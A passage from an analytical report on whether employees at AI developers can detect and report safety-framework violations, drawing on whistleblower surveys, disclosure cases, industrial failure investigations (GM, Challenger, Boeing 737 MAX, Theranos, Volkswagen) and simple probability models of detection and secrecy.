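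People who had noticed something often could not tell whether it was serious. Few colleagues understood the technical issue well enough to advise them, there was little precedent for what is acceptable, and nondisclosure agreements kept them from describing the details to anyone else. OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024) calls the lack of a trusted, neutral adviser a major obstacle. OAISIS then launched a free service that passes insiders' anonymous questions to outside experts. Offering this service gives it some incentive to find such a problem, but its survey results also support this claim.

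For that survey, AIWI created a separate link for each company and sent the links to employees directly and through its network. It later added a public call for responses. Koch described the results while the survey was still running.

| What respondents said | Share | Step it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| They had low confidence in their ability to judge risks | About half | Recognising a violation |
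| They did not know about a reporting policy that their company says it has | 55% | Reporting |
| They could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers | Over 90% | Reporting |
| They had little or no confidence that the government would understand or act on a concern | 100% | Reporting |
| They wanted companies to publish their whistleblowing policies | 100% | Reporting |

These answers do not show whether respondents had access to the facts. An evaluator may doubt her judgement because the science is unsettled or because she cannot see the training records, and the first row would include both cases.

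Koch went through the figures without saying how many people had answered. If 20 people had answered, and they were a random sample, "about half" would be compatible with a true share from 27% to 73%, and "100%" with a true share as low as 83%. The real uncertainty is larger, because people who answer a whistleblowing group's survey are not a random sample.

The comments AIWI published help explain the low awareness. In AIWI's *AI Companies*, one respondent said they knew little about their company's procedures and that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected that using official channels would lead to subtle penalties rather than dismissal. A former insider said managers automatically learned when someone had taken training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI also cites research by NAVEX, a compliance company, which suggests that employees in other industries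 are often unaware of their reporting channels too.

### The survey with Coventry University

AIWI has since developed a more careful survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. AIWI has promised a report but has apparently not published one yet, so readers can assess only the survey's design.

Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take AIWI's survey. The core survey takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. Respondents may skip any question, including the one about their employer. To keep out impostors, AIWI uses separate entry links, looks for odd patterns in how people move through the pages, and asks trivial questions that only an insider could answer.

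AIWI lists four topics: awareness of concerns that could be raised, barriers to speaking up, how people evaluate concerns, and disclosure channels. The third is the closest to asking whether employees can detect violations. Depending on how the questions are worded, the answers could show whether people lack expertise or lack access. The list does not include whether staff can find out what another team did.

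### Scraps of evidence about seeing

AIWI has said little about access to information, and only in conversation. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that OpenAI seemed relatively siloed and that some other developers shared more internally, though he called this hearsay. He guessed that a few thousand people worldwide could spot the most serious problems, and that many more, including suppliers and outside evaluators, have some of the relevant information. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, recalled a former OpenAI employee saying that he often couldn't tell the person next to him what he was working on.

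Labenz had a similar experience as an outside tester of GPT-4 in 2022. He thought OpenAI's testing was too small and its safeguards too weak, but he could judge only his own part of the programme and did not know what else the company had already tested or observed. He took his concerns to OpenAI's board, and the company removed him from the programme. He says testers of later models have received much more information.

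### Twenty-two cases of people who spoke

AIWI has also collected cases from public sources for *AI and Tech Whistleblowers Stories*, which presents six named whistleblowers and sixteen anonymous disclosures chosen from more than 70 cases. AIWI asked the whistleblowers it could reach to review the accounts but did not contact the companies.

The six named cases date from 2018 to 2024 and extend well beyond frontier AI. They include those of Frances Haugen, who disclosed Facebook's internal documents about social media, and Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla. In four of the six, the person first raised the concern inside the company. AIWI notes that all six cases had some effect on the company, but its collection would very likely have missed a case that changed nothing and never reached a newspaper.

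The anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026 and became public mainly through journalists. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* lists seven about OpenAI, six about xAI, two about Meta and one about Anthropic, although AIWI's summary gives six for OpenAI and five for xAI. The number of sources per case ranges from one to more than 30. Some sources did not work for a developer. The story about xAI's Pentagon contract relied on a former Pentagon official, and the one about the use of xAI's Grok model to monitor federal workers relied on people familiar with a government office.

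One disclosure closely resembles the violation at the hypothetical company. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days and had run tests on earlier versions of models than the ones it released. Its sources were eight people familiar with the testing, including a tester of the o3 model. So at least some people around OpenAI could see that the tested and released versions differed. AIWI's summary does not show whether any one of them knew this first-hand or the newspaper pieced it together from several accounts. Whether OpenAI's conduct was a safety violation depends on what it had promised for each model.

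In other cases, employees had to piece together much less information. More than 30 current and former xAI workers described users' requests for child sexual abuse material, which they had seen in their daily work labelling conversations. A single Meta employee could expose a policy that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, because the policy was written in one document.

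Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, assembled a broader set of cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They conclude that an AI whistleblower programme would work better with rewards, protection and anonymous reporting. Their cases are suited to studying why people come forward, but they cover only people who saw something and reported it, so they cannot show how many nearby colleagues saw nothing.

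### Earlier interviews and expert surveys

Before AIWI began, Gladstone AI, a four-person firm, interviewed people in the field for a report to the US State Department, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), which appeared in March 2024. According to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, the work began in October 2022 and involved more than 200 people, including researchers and executives at leading AI developers, cybersecurity experts and national security officials. That number is sometimes mistaken for a count of worried AI employees.

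GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes Gladstone's interviews as being about which risks kept people up at night, a topic that invites worries. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reported that staff had shared concerns privately and that Gladstone named neither them nor their employers. One described a "lax approach to safety" at their company. Jeremie Harris, who co-wrote the report, told TIME that the project had become a "de-facto clearing house" for such concerns.

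The Washington Times (2024) reports that Gladstone learned of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision, which a colleague at the next desk could notice. An insider also told Gladstone about a conversation between an AI worker and a security official. The companies aren't named, so outsiders can't check either account, and both describe AI developers as they were more than two years ago.

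*Towards best practices in AGI safety* reports a 2023 survey on what AI developers should do. Researchers wrote to 92 experts from AI developers, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. They rated 50 statements, and 98% agreed, for example, that developers should test for dangerous capabilities before release. An employee can agree with that statement without knowing whether her own company does this testing.

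Asking the companies has not shown what their staff can see either. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) contains 16 questions to developers, all about their reporting policies. The four companies that answered the detailed questions all said they protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, even without certainty. Employees who doubt their judgement would benefit from knowing this, but many may never have read the policy.

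### Larger surveys in other workplaces

Surveys of the general workforce do include questions about what people have observed. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, has asked federal staff whether they had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the previous year. About 18% said yes in 1992 and about 11% in 2010. Roughly half of those who said yes in 1992 had reported what they saw. The most common reason for not reporting was the belief that nothing would be done, followed by fear of reprisal.

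The Global Business Ethics Survey, run by the non-profit Ethics & Compliance Initiative, also covers private companies. In its 2017 survey of American workers, 47% had observed misconduct in the past year, and 69% of those had reported it. The 47% is not directly comparable with the other survey's figure, because this survey counts a wider range of misconduct, including lying and abusive behaviour.

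If AI employees resemble federal workers, doubt that anyone will act may keep more of them silent than fear does. AIWI found that no respondent had much confidence in the government, which is consistent with this. A reward does little for an employee who expects the regulator to ignore her report, since she would be paid only if the report led to action.

Both surveys measure how many employees observed wrongdoing separately from how many reported it, which makes them more useful than most of the evidence available for AI. But they count only wrongdoing that someone recognised. The share of federal staff who observed wrongdoing fell from 18% to 11%, which could mean that agencies behaved better or that employees saw less of what their agencies did.

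### Who answers, and what they cannot know

The share of employees who say they have observed a violation can be a misleading measure of how many violations a company commits. Suppose companies A and B each have 200 employees. A commits one violation, in an open office where 40 people see it. B commits five, each seen by two people, for a total of 10 observers. If every employee answered a survey honestly, 20% of A's staff and 5% of B's would say they had observed a violation, even though B committed five times as many.

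Not every employee takes part in a survey, and those with a grievance or a strong interest in safety are more likely to answer a whistleblowing group, which would raise the share reporting problems. Fear would lower that share if the people who know most also have the most to lose by answering. In February 2026 The Information reported, citing one source, that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages and documents to find out who had seen leaked information. An engineer who read that story might well avoid a survey about misconduct, even on her own phone.

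Anonymity also makes answers harder to check. AIWI promises that it collects no metadata, but says on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, to catch fake responses. This monitoring may cover only harmless data such as timing, but a cautious employee could reasonably hesitate to take part. Companies can also make it harder to recruit respondents. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for public whistleblowing policies.

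### Questions that would measure detectability

A survey about detectability would ask about a specific, recent release, and about facts rather than feelings. It could include these questions:

- Do you know which checkpoint the evaluators tested and which one customers received? If not, could you look up both today without asking for permission?
- Which tests did the company's safety framework require for this release, and how do you know whether each one took place?
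- If you saw a security incident, could you find out whether the company had notified the authorities?
- Which safeguards must be running when staff use the most capable internal model, and can you check that they are?
- In the past year, did you need a fact from another team to judge a safety concern and fail to get it? Was the obstacle a lack of access, a lack of time or worry about asking?
- A model trained for five more weeks after its tests, and the company released it without new ones. Did this break the framework? If you cannot tell, what else would you need to know?

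The last question gives the respondent all the facts of the case, so it tests only whether they recognize a violation, while the others test whether they have access to the facts. "How do you know?" is essential because the training team in the hypothetical company would have given a confident but wrong answer. An outside group could not ask for the actual version names without inviting a leak, but an auditor inside the company could compare the answers with the company's records.

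The choice of respondents matters as much as the wording of the questions. One well-placed person is enough to detect a violation, so averaging answers across the staff can mislead. If three employees out of 1,000 could spot a mismatched checkpoint, a random sample of 200 would miss all three about half the time and wrongly suggest that nobody could detect it. It would be better to question everyone who handles evaluation records, training logs or release approvals, and check whether any one of them can answer questions about both versions.

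## Investigations of failures in other divided organisations

Investigations of disasters in older industries give the most detailed evidence of how employees can collectively know all the facts about a danger without anyone putting them together. Investigators can read old emails and work out what each person knew on a particular day, whereas engineers answering a survey can report only what they believe they know, and outsiders can't easily check their answers. But companies where an employee caught the problem in time seldom face an official inquiry, so these cases can show how detection fails but not how often.

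### The General Motors ignition switch

In 2014 General Motors (GM) recalled the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars because the key could slip from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. By June GM had linked the defect to 13 deaths and 54 crashes, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* (2014). GM's compensation fund later accepted 124 death claims.

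GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken a decade. In *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, Valukas (2014) found that different groups of people held the relevant facts.

One engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, knew that the switch was too weak. In January 2002 the supplier, Delphi, tested the switch, and every set of samples fell below GM's specification. DeGiorgio went ahead anyway, and Fortune (2014) reports that Valukas's team could not find anybody else who knew. Delphi's staff had the test results, but they did not work for GM.

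Many more people knew that the cars stalled. At a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), the subcommittee's chairman recalled that GM's engineers had knocked the ignition off with their knees during test drives. In February 2005 GM told its dealers about the problem and suggested that customers take unnecessary items off their key chains. But GM's engineers did not generally consider a stall in a moving car a safety problem, because they thought the driver could still steer to the side of the road, so they debated whether a repair was worth the cost. A presentation that March listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch.

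Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, told the Senate that the engineers who investigated the stalls in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags would fail with the key in "accessory". GM had a committee that brought together engineers from different vehicle systems to recognise when a problem in one part of the car affected another. The stalls came before this committee in March 2005, but it did not connect them to the airbags.

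GM staff had begun to notice the airbag failures by 2007, but did not use the information in GM's own databases to trace them to the ignition switch. People outside GM made the connection that year, including a Wisconsin state trooper who had investigated a fatal crash. He knew the position of the key in the wreck and had found GM's notice to dealers.

DeGiorgio had made the problem harder to trace by approving a stronger switch in 2006 but keeping the old part number. A GM investigator later saw that the airbag failures stopped after model year 2007 and wondered whether someone had changed the switch. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that DeGiorgio denied it in 2009 and again under oath. He told Valukas that he did not remember approving the change. A handful of engineers in other departments had received copies of emails describing the new part,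 but Insurance Journal (2014) reports that they apparently did not take in the information.

An expert working for the family of a young woman who had died in a Cobalt found the answer in 2013, when he took apart an old switch and a new one and compared them. McSwain Engineering (2014) found that turning the key out of "run" took 9.24 newton-centimetres of torque on a 2005 switch and 17.57 on a replacement. GM's investigators could have compared the switches at any time in the previous seven years, but they believed the switches were identical because they had the same part number.

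GM broke the law by failing to report a safety defect on time. Car makers must tell the US safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), about a safety defect within five working days, and GM agreed to pay $35 million for missing that deadline (NHTSA, 2014). GM's engineers could have known every fact about the stalls and still missed the violation if they did not know that a stall counts as a safety defect. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* notes that stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls, and that GM had lost a court case on the point.

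The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, also thinks Valukas was too lenient on GM. It says he interviewed nobody about the 2001 decision to use the weaker design, and ignored 2,004 death and injury claims that GM had sent to NHTSA. GM paid for the investigation, so the finding that one engineer acted alone deserves some caution. The claims also mean that NHTSA, the regulator, had its own evidence. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General later found that weaknesses in how NHTSA chose what to investigate had undermined its efforts to identify needed recalls.

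### Secrecy that nobody intends

Valukas found no conspiracy at GM. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had described a similar pattern at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She called it structural secrecy, meaning that an organisation's division of labour, hierarchy and specialised language can hide a risk from the people responsible for managing it, even if nobody intends to.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In the cold, a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets had failed to contain the hot gas inside. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had first seen damage to these seals in 1981. After each flight, they and their NASA counterparts analysed the damage and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The reports became shorter as they went up the levels of review, so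 senior managers saw a familiar problem with an approved explanation. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued against flying in the cold, but their managers overruled them. The NASA officials who made the final decision to launch never heard about the dispute.

The engineers could not prove their case that evening, partly because they looked only at flights with damaged seals, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also included flights with undamaged seals. Of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above, four had shown signs of heat damage to the seals, and every launch below that temperature had. Thiokol and NASA had the records of all these flights, but nobody had put them in one chart.

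Some of those involved disagreed with Vaughan's emphasis. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, maintained that managers had ignored a clear warning. Both accounts can be right, because the engineers recognised the danger and said so, but the organisation's structure kept their objection from the officials who could have stopped the launch.

Structural secrecy matters for AI developers because it can arise even without rules restricting who may see what. An engineer looking for misconduct would also find no one to report, only colleagues who had done their own jobs properly.

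### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces how the software changed and who knew about it. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the account comes from Boeing's own emails and test records, so the basic chronology is fairly reliable.

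Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only at high speed, and to move the stabiliser, a surface on the aircraft's tail, by at most 0.6 degrees. On 30 March 2016 two senior managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. The same morning, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not determine whether the pilot did.

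In November 2016, in messages that became public in 2019, the pilot told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators, because MCAS now worked at low speed. The colleague replied that nobody had told them. In January 2017, the pilot asked the FAA to remove MCAS from another training document. Prosecutors later charged him with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Whatever he intended, he had described one version of MCAS to the FAA while Boeing was building another. He found out about eight months later, and his discovery did not lead Boeing to correct the manual.

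The FAA was also divided. Documents about MCAS belonged to two separate certification plans, and the FAA had left Boeing to check most such plans. An international panel of regulators found that information about MCAS had reached "disconnected groups", and that some of the key documents did not mention its extension to low speeds. Boeing replied that it had told the FAA about the final design many times and that FAA staff had watched the new version in test flights. Both accounts can be true, because the staff who watched the flights may not have been the ones who approved the manual.

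Boeing employees had also tried to keep attention away from MCAS. In 2013 a group of them worried that presenting it as new would bring "greater certification and training impact", so they decided to use the name inside the company and describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing later defended itself by saying it had disclosed MCAS by name, repeatedly and even as a new system, and the committee's staff accept that it did not hide the system's existence. Still, an FAA engineer who heard MCAS described as a small addition to a familiar system had less reason to ask questions.

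Boeing's authorised representatives, who worked for Boeing but checked designs on the FAA's behalf, were the employees best placed to connect the facts. In 2012, a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Between 2015 and 2018, six internal documents mentioned the slow response, and at least four authorised representatives prepared, approved or received them. The committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA about the result, and no rule specifically required them to do so.

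In December 2015, one of these representatives rightly asked whether MCAS depended on a single sensor, which it did. The following June, another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor failed, and a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. When a third engineer asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue, a colleague wrote that they were not, except that a pilot might fight the system and gradually put the aircraft out of balance. Participants in a meeting on 22 June 2016 discussed both the faulty readings and the repeated activations, and concluded that Boeing did not need to redesign the software.

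So Boeing did bring together the relevant people and several of the relevant facts, as GM had done with its committee, but those people misjudged the facts. They might have done better with information from elsewhere in the company. Boeing had already built a version of MCAS for a military tanker that used at least two sensors and allowed only one movement per activation.

After the first crash, FAA staff reviewed how the agency had certified MCAS. They found gaps in the information Boeing had provided, but no breach of the rules. An engineer who had known everything about MCAS in 2016 would have had a strong safety concern but, in the FAA's view, no violation to report.

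### Failed quality checks at Theranos

Theranos, a Californian start-up, claimed that it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, deliberately kept teams apart. John Carreyrou, the journalist whose reporting exposed the company, writes in *Bad Blood* (2018) that they discouraged departments from talking to one another and said this was necessary to protect trade secrets. Few employees knew that Theranos ran most of its tests on ordinary machines from other manufacturers.

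Despite this separation, two recent graduates saw that the company's own device was unreliable. Erika Cheung worked in the laboratory and Tyler Shultz had worked on checking the device's accuracy. Laboratories routinely test their machines with samples whose correct results they already know, and the Theranos device often failed these tests. Cheung later testified that staff could discard outlying values to get an acceptable result. Cheung and Shultz could tell that the device fell short of Theranos's public claims of accuracy by comparing its readings with the known results, without seeing the company's accounts or the engineers' designs.

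Shultz was less sure about another practice. Regulators check laboratories by sending them samples to analyse, and Theranos analysed these on the ordinary machines, even for tests that it ran on its own device for patients. He described this to New York State's health department under a false name, without identifying the company. An official replied that it amounted to cheating, which confirmed Shultz's suspicion that it was a violation.

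Shultz then wrote to Holmes, and Balwani sent back an insulting reply. Both employees resigned in April 2014. They talked to Carreyrou, who combined their accounts with those of other former employees and published his first article in October 2015. Cheung had complained to the federal laboratory regulator the month before, and its inspectors concluded that problems in Theranos's laboratory put patients in immediate danger. Theranos's lawyers pursued both whistleblowers, and Shultz's parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defence.

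Most of this account comes from the whistleblowers and a journalist who relied on them, but the inspection and the evidence at Holmes's trial, where a jury convicted her of defrauding investors, support the main points. The case suggests that junior staff can still see a violation when a company separates its teams very strictly, if one team's ordinary work includes comparing results with a known answer.

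### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Some Volkswagen employees knew about the company's emissions violation from the start because they had built the software that caused it. The software, installed in diesel cars, recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. Engineers began designing it in about 2006, and others later helped to conceal it.

The first public evidence of Volkswagen's emissions cheating came from researchers at West Virginia University. A non-profit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, had hired them to measure diesel emissions on the road, and they were not looking for cheating. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for over a year before it admitted the cheating to regulators in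 September 2015.

Someone at Volkswagen could therefore almost certainly detect the violation. The obstacle was reporting it, and a reward might have helped with that. At GM and Boeing, a reward would first have had to motivate someone to collect facts from several departments.

### Thirty whistleblowers and what they knew

In March 2026, Beri and Baker studied detection by starting with people who had reported wrongdoing and examining how much they knew. They randomly selected 30 cases from 1970 onwards from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. For each case, they spent 90 minutes to three hours reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the report.

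The estimates are ranges where the sources did not settle a question. For example, 17 of the 30 whistleblowers definitely suffered retaliation and three more may have, so the estimated rate is 57 to 67%.

| Feature of the case | Share |
|---|---|
| The whistleblower worked for the organisation responsible | At least 90% |
| The whistleblower was a mid-level employee or executive | About 80% of insiders |
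| The whistleblower had "complete" knowledge of the wrongdoing | At least 90% |
| The whistleblower had taken part in the wrongdoing | 20–33% |
| The wrongdoing was continuing rather than a single event | 80% |
| The first report came within a year of the discovery | At least 67% |
| The first report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| The final report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |
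| The whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |

Nine in ten whistleblowers in the sample understood the whole of the wrongdoing, but this figure may overstate how much employees usually know. The sample includes only people who reported successfully, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, and people who know more are more likely to report and to convince others. The figure is therefore weak evidence that compartmentalisation is a smaller problem than the cases of GM and Boeing suggest.

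Suppose large organisations commit 1,000 violations. In 100 of them, some employee knows the full story, and 27 of these lead to a successful report. In the other 900, nobody knows the full story, and only three lead to a successful report, because an employee reports a fragment and a regulator works out the rest. A study of all 30 successful whistleblowers would find that 90% had complete knowledge, even though only 10% of the violations had a fully informed insider. The study would also find 90% if 900 of the 1,000 violations had such an insider and people with partial knowledge were just as likely to succeed, so the figure alone doesn't show how common fully informed insiders are.

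Beri and Baker describe people's knowledge as "complete" even if they knew only the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, such as the existence of a large fraud but not the exact sum. The field describes what people knew about the wrongdoing they reported, and some of them may have started with a single odd fact and then spent months investigating. Anyone who gave up while investigating would be missing from the data.

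The figure on seniority has the same weakness. Beri and Baker suggest that executives are common in their sample because they have the most access to information. Executives may also be more credible to a journalist, or more likely to end up on a list of notable cases. At Theranos, two of the most junior people in the company were enough to expose its failures.

Beri and Baker tried to compensate for the missing cases by recording what was known about colleagues who had kept quiet, but this information was too sparse to publish. To estimate detectability, a researcher would need to start with violations that were discovered in some other way, such as through an accident or a random audit, and find out whether any insider had known enough to report them. Valukas and the House committee each did this for one failure, which is too few to estimate a rate.

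The retaliation figure is more useful, though no more representative. It shows that serious harm was common even among people whose reports succeeded and became well known. People whose reports failed may have fared better or worse. How to weigh such losses against a payment is a question for the design of rewards.

### Lessons for AI developers

The table shows what someone had to compare in each case and who eventually did so. The last column measures time from the earliest point when someone inside the organisation could have started to notice.

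| Case | What someone had to compare | Insiders best placed to do it | Who did it | Time until it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM | Old switch with new; stalls with airbag failures | The committee of engineers from different systems | An expert for a victim's family | About 11 years |
| Challenger | Seal damage with temperature, across all flights | Booster engineers at Thiokol and NASA | A presidential commission | More than 4 years |
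| Boeing | The redesigned software with what the FAA had approved; reaction times with the four-second assumption | Authorised representatives | Crash investigators and Congress | More than 2 years after the redesign |
| Theranos | The device's readings with known values | Laboratory staff | Junior employees, then a newspaper | About 2 years after patient testing began |
| Volkswagen | Emissions in the test with emissions on the road | Engineers who already knew | University researchers | About 8 years |

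GM's unchanged part number is the closest parallel to a mismatched checkpoint. In both cases one label refers to two different things, so everyone who relies on it reasonably but wrongly concludes that they are the same. AI developers could avoid this more easily than a car maker, because a computer can compare two files in seconds, while someone had to take GM's switches apart. But this helps only if the rules require the comparison, since GM's investigators had access to both switches for years without discovering the difference.

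Like the staff who check an AI developer's compliance with its own framework, Boeing's authorised representatives worked for the company they were checking. They also had a formal duty to the FAA, which an AI developer's staff may not have to any regulator, yet a crucial test result did not reach the agency. The duty to act in the FAA's interest was too general. A rule that named the kinds of result to report, including any that an internal tester rates as catastrophic, would have left them less to interpret.

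The meetings at GM and Boeing also suggest that developers need to do more than bring their teams together. OpenAI's staff faced a similar choice in June 2026 after they traced the suspicious traffic, and they let the test continue. In all three cases, people treated a warning as a routine technical matter. It might help if someone at such meetings had the task of asking which duty applies and the authority to reopen a decision that a problem is not about safety.

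The Theranos case is more encouraging, because an AI developer could give ordinary staff a check similar to the laboratory's known samples. It could publish its evaluation scores internally and let staff rerun a few harmless tests on the released version. An employee who found a large difference in scores would know that something had changed, without needing access to the training records. Small differences would be harder to interpret, since a model's answers vary from run to run. A later version could also get the same scores on those tests while being more dangerous in other ways.

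Other features of these cases do not apply to AI companies. The owner of a Cobalt had the switch, and West Virginia's researchers could test a Volkswagen on the road. An AI company's customers can usually only query a model over the internet, so they can test its behaviour but not inspect its internals. Police officers and professional investigators also examined crashes, but a skipped evaluation may do no visible harm for years. Shultz could ask an official about a practice that laboratory rules already covered, whereas an AI employee with a similar doubt may be asking about a vague promise that the company wrote itself.

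AI developers also change their products faster than GM did, often replacing a model within months. GM's weak switches stayed on the road for about a decade, so the old parts were still available when someone eventually examined them. If an AI developer deletes an old checkpoint or the logs from its evaluation, even an investigator with full access may be unable to establish which version the staff tested.

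## Models of divided knowledge and of paid reporting

Old records help an investigator after a failure, but a regulator can't use them to predict whether rewards or wider access to information would bring more violations to light. The regulator can compare the two with a simple formula. Nobody has measured its inputs at an AI developer, so the numbers in the examples are only illustrative.

### Counting the people who know enough

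Suppose that m employees each hold all the facts that show a violation. Each of them recognises it with probability q and, having recognised it, reports it with probability r. A single employee therefore reports with probability qr and stays silent with probability 1 − qr. If the employees act independently, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − qr)^m, so the chance of at least one report is

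1 − (1 − qr)^m

Detectability leaves out the decision to report, so its formula is 1 − (1 − q)^m.

Suppose a company with 2,000 employees releases a different checkpoint from the one it tested. Sixty employees know which version customers received, and 40 know which version the evaluators tested. If this knowledge were spread at random, an average of 1.2 people would know both facts (60 × 40 ÷ 2,000), and there would be a 71% chance that at least one person did. In real companies, knowledge is not spread at random. A dozen people might know both facts if the two teams share a weekly meeting, and nobody might if the company keeps the teams strictly apart.

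The table assumes that each informed person has a 50% chance of recognising the violation. It compares a 10% chance of reporting with the 30% chance that would result if a reward tripled people's willingness to report.

| People who know both facts | Chance of a report if r = 10% | Chance of a report if r = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 5% | 15% |
| 12 | 46% | 86% |
| 100 | 99% | Almost 100% |

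The reward raises the chance of a report by 40 percentage points when 12 people know both facts, but by only 10 points when one person does. It adds nothing when nobody knows both, and almost nothing when 100 people do, because one of them would probably have reported anyway. With only one witness, even a reward that made her certain to report any violation she recognised could not raise the chance above 50%, because she would recognise the violation only half the time.

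Colleagues can also put the facts together in conversation. The company has 2,400 possible pairs in which one person knows fact A and the other knows fact B. If each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of comparing the right facts before the release, there is a 91% chance that at least one pair does so. If codenames and separate nondisclosure agreements reduce each pair's chance to 1 in 10,000, the overall chance falls to 21%. Restrictions on conversation can therefore matter as much as restrictions on file access.

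The formula overstates the chance of a report if employees stay silent for a shared reason, such as the belief among GM's engineers that a stalling car was not a safety problem. Suppose all 12 informed employees rely on the same senior colleague to say whether the framework applies, so that either all of them recognise the violation or none does. The chance of a report falls from 46% to 36%. If they judge the violation separately but share the decision to report, perhaps because they all fear the same manager, the chance is 10%. If they share both, it is 5%, the same as with one informed employee. Each of them may also keep quiet because they expect one of the other 11 to report.

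### How long secrets last

The formula treats reporting as a single opportunity, but a violation can stay secret for years and give employees many chances to report it. The physicist David Robert Grimes modelled this in order to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, gives the chance L that a secret has come out after t years as

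L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

N is the number of people who keep the secret, and p is each person's chance of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The formula for φ is the detection formula with p in place of qr and N in place of m.

Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders had exposed. He assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out, and calculated the lowest p consistent with that assumption.

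| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance of internet users | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

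At the lowest rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure, and about 1,250 could do so for ten years. If everyone at the 2,000-person AI company knew a secret, the chance of exposure within five years would be 4% at the lowest rate and 86% at the highest, which is too wide a range to help a regulator much.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the headcounts. Grimes used the NSA's entire staff for PRISM, although he says far fewer would have known about the programme. He chose the larger number because it gives a lower p, and he wanted to be generous to the conspiracy theories. If only 100 people at the NSA had understood PRISM, the same calculation would give a p 300 times as high. Grimes's p therefore combines the chance that an employee has the facts with the chances that she recognises and reports them, and a company or regulator would need to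 know these chances separately.

In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the independent philosopher Kurtis Hagen makes this objection and several others. Grimes could study only secrets that came out, and nobody knows how many did not. An organisation's size is also a poor guide to how many of its staff could discover a particular secret. Hagen thinks a few hundred people might have been able to expose a faked Moon landing, whereas Grimes counted all 411,000 who worked for NASA at its peak. Grimes had already argued that other scientists would catch a small group that falsified its data. This defence is reasonable where outsiders can repeat the experiment, but they cannot repeat an AI developer's unpublished safety tests.

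Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that his employer gave the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and the NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney also raised concerns. Little changed until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. Peter Buxtun, a health official, tried repeatedly to stop the Tuskegee study before the press took up his story in 1972, even though its researchers had published their methods in medical journals. An AI employee who knows both version numbers but can't take the records with her might report the violation and achieve nothing.

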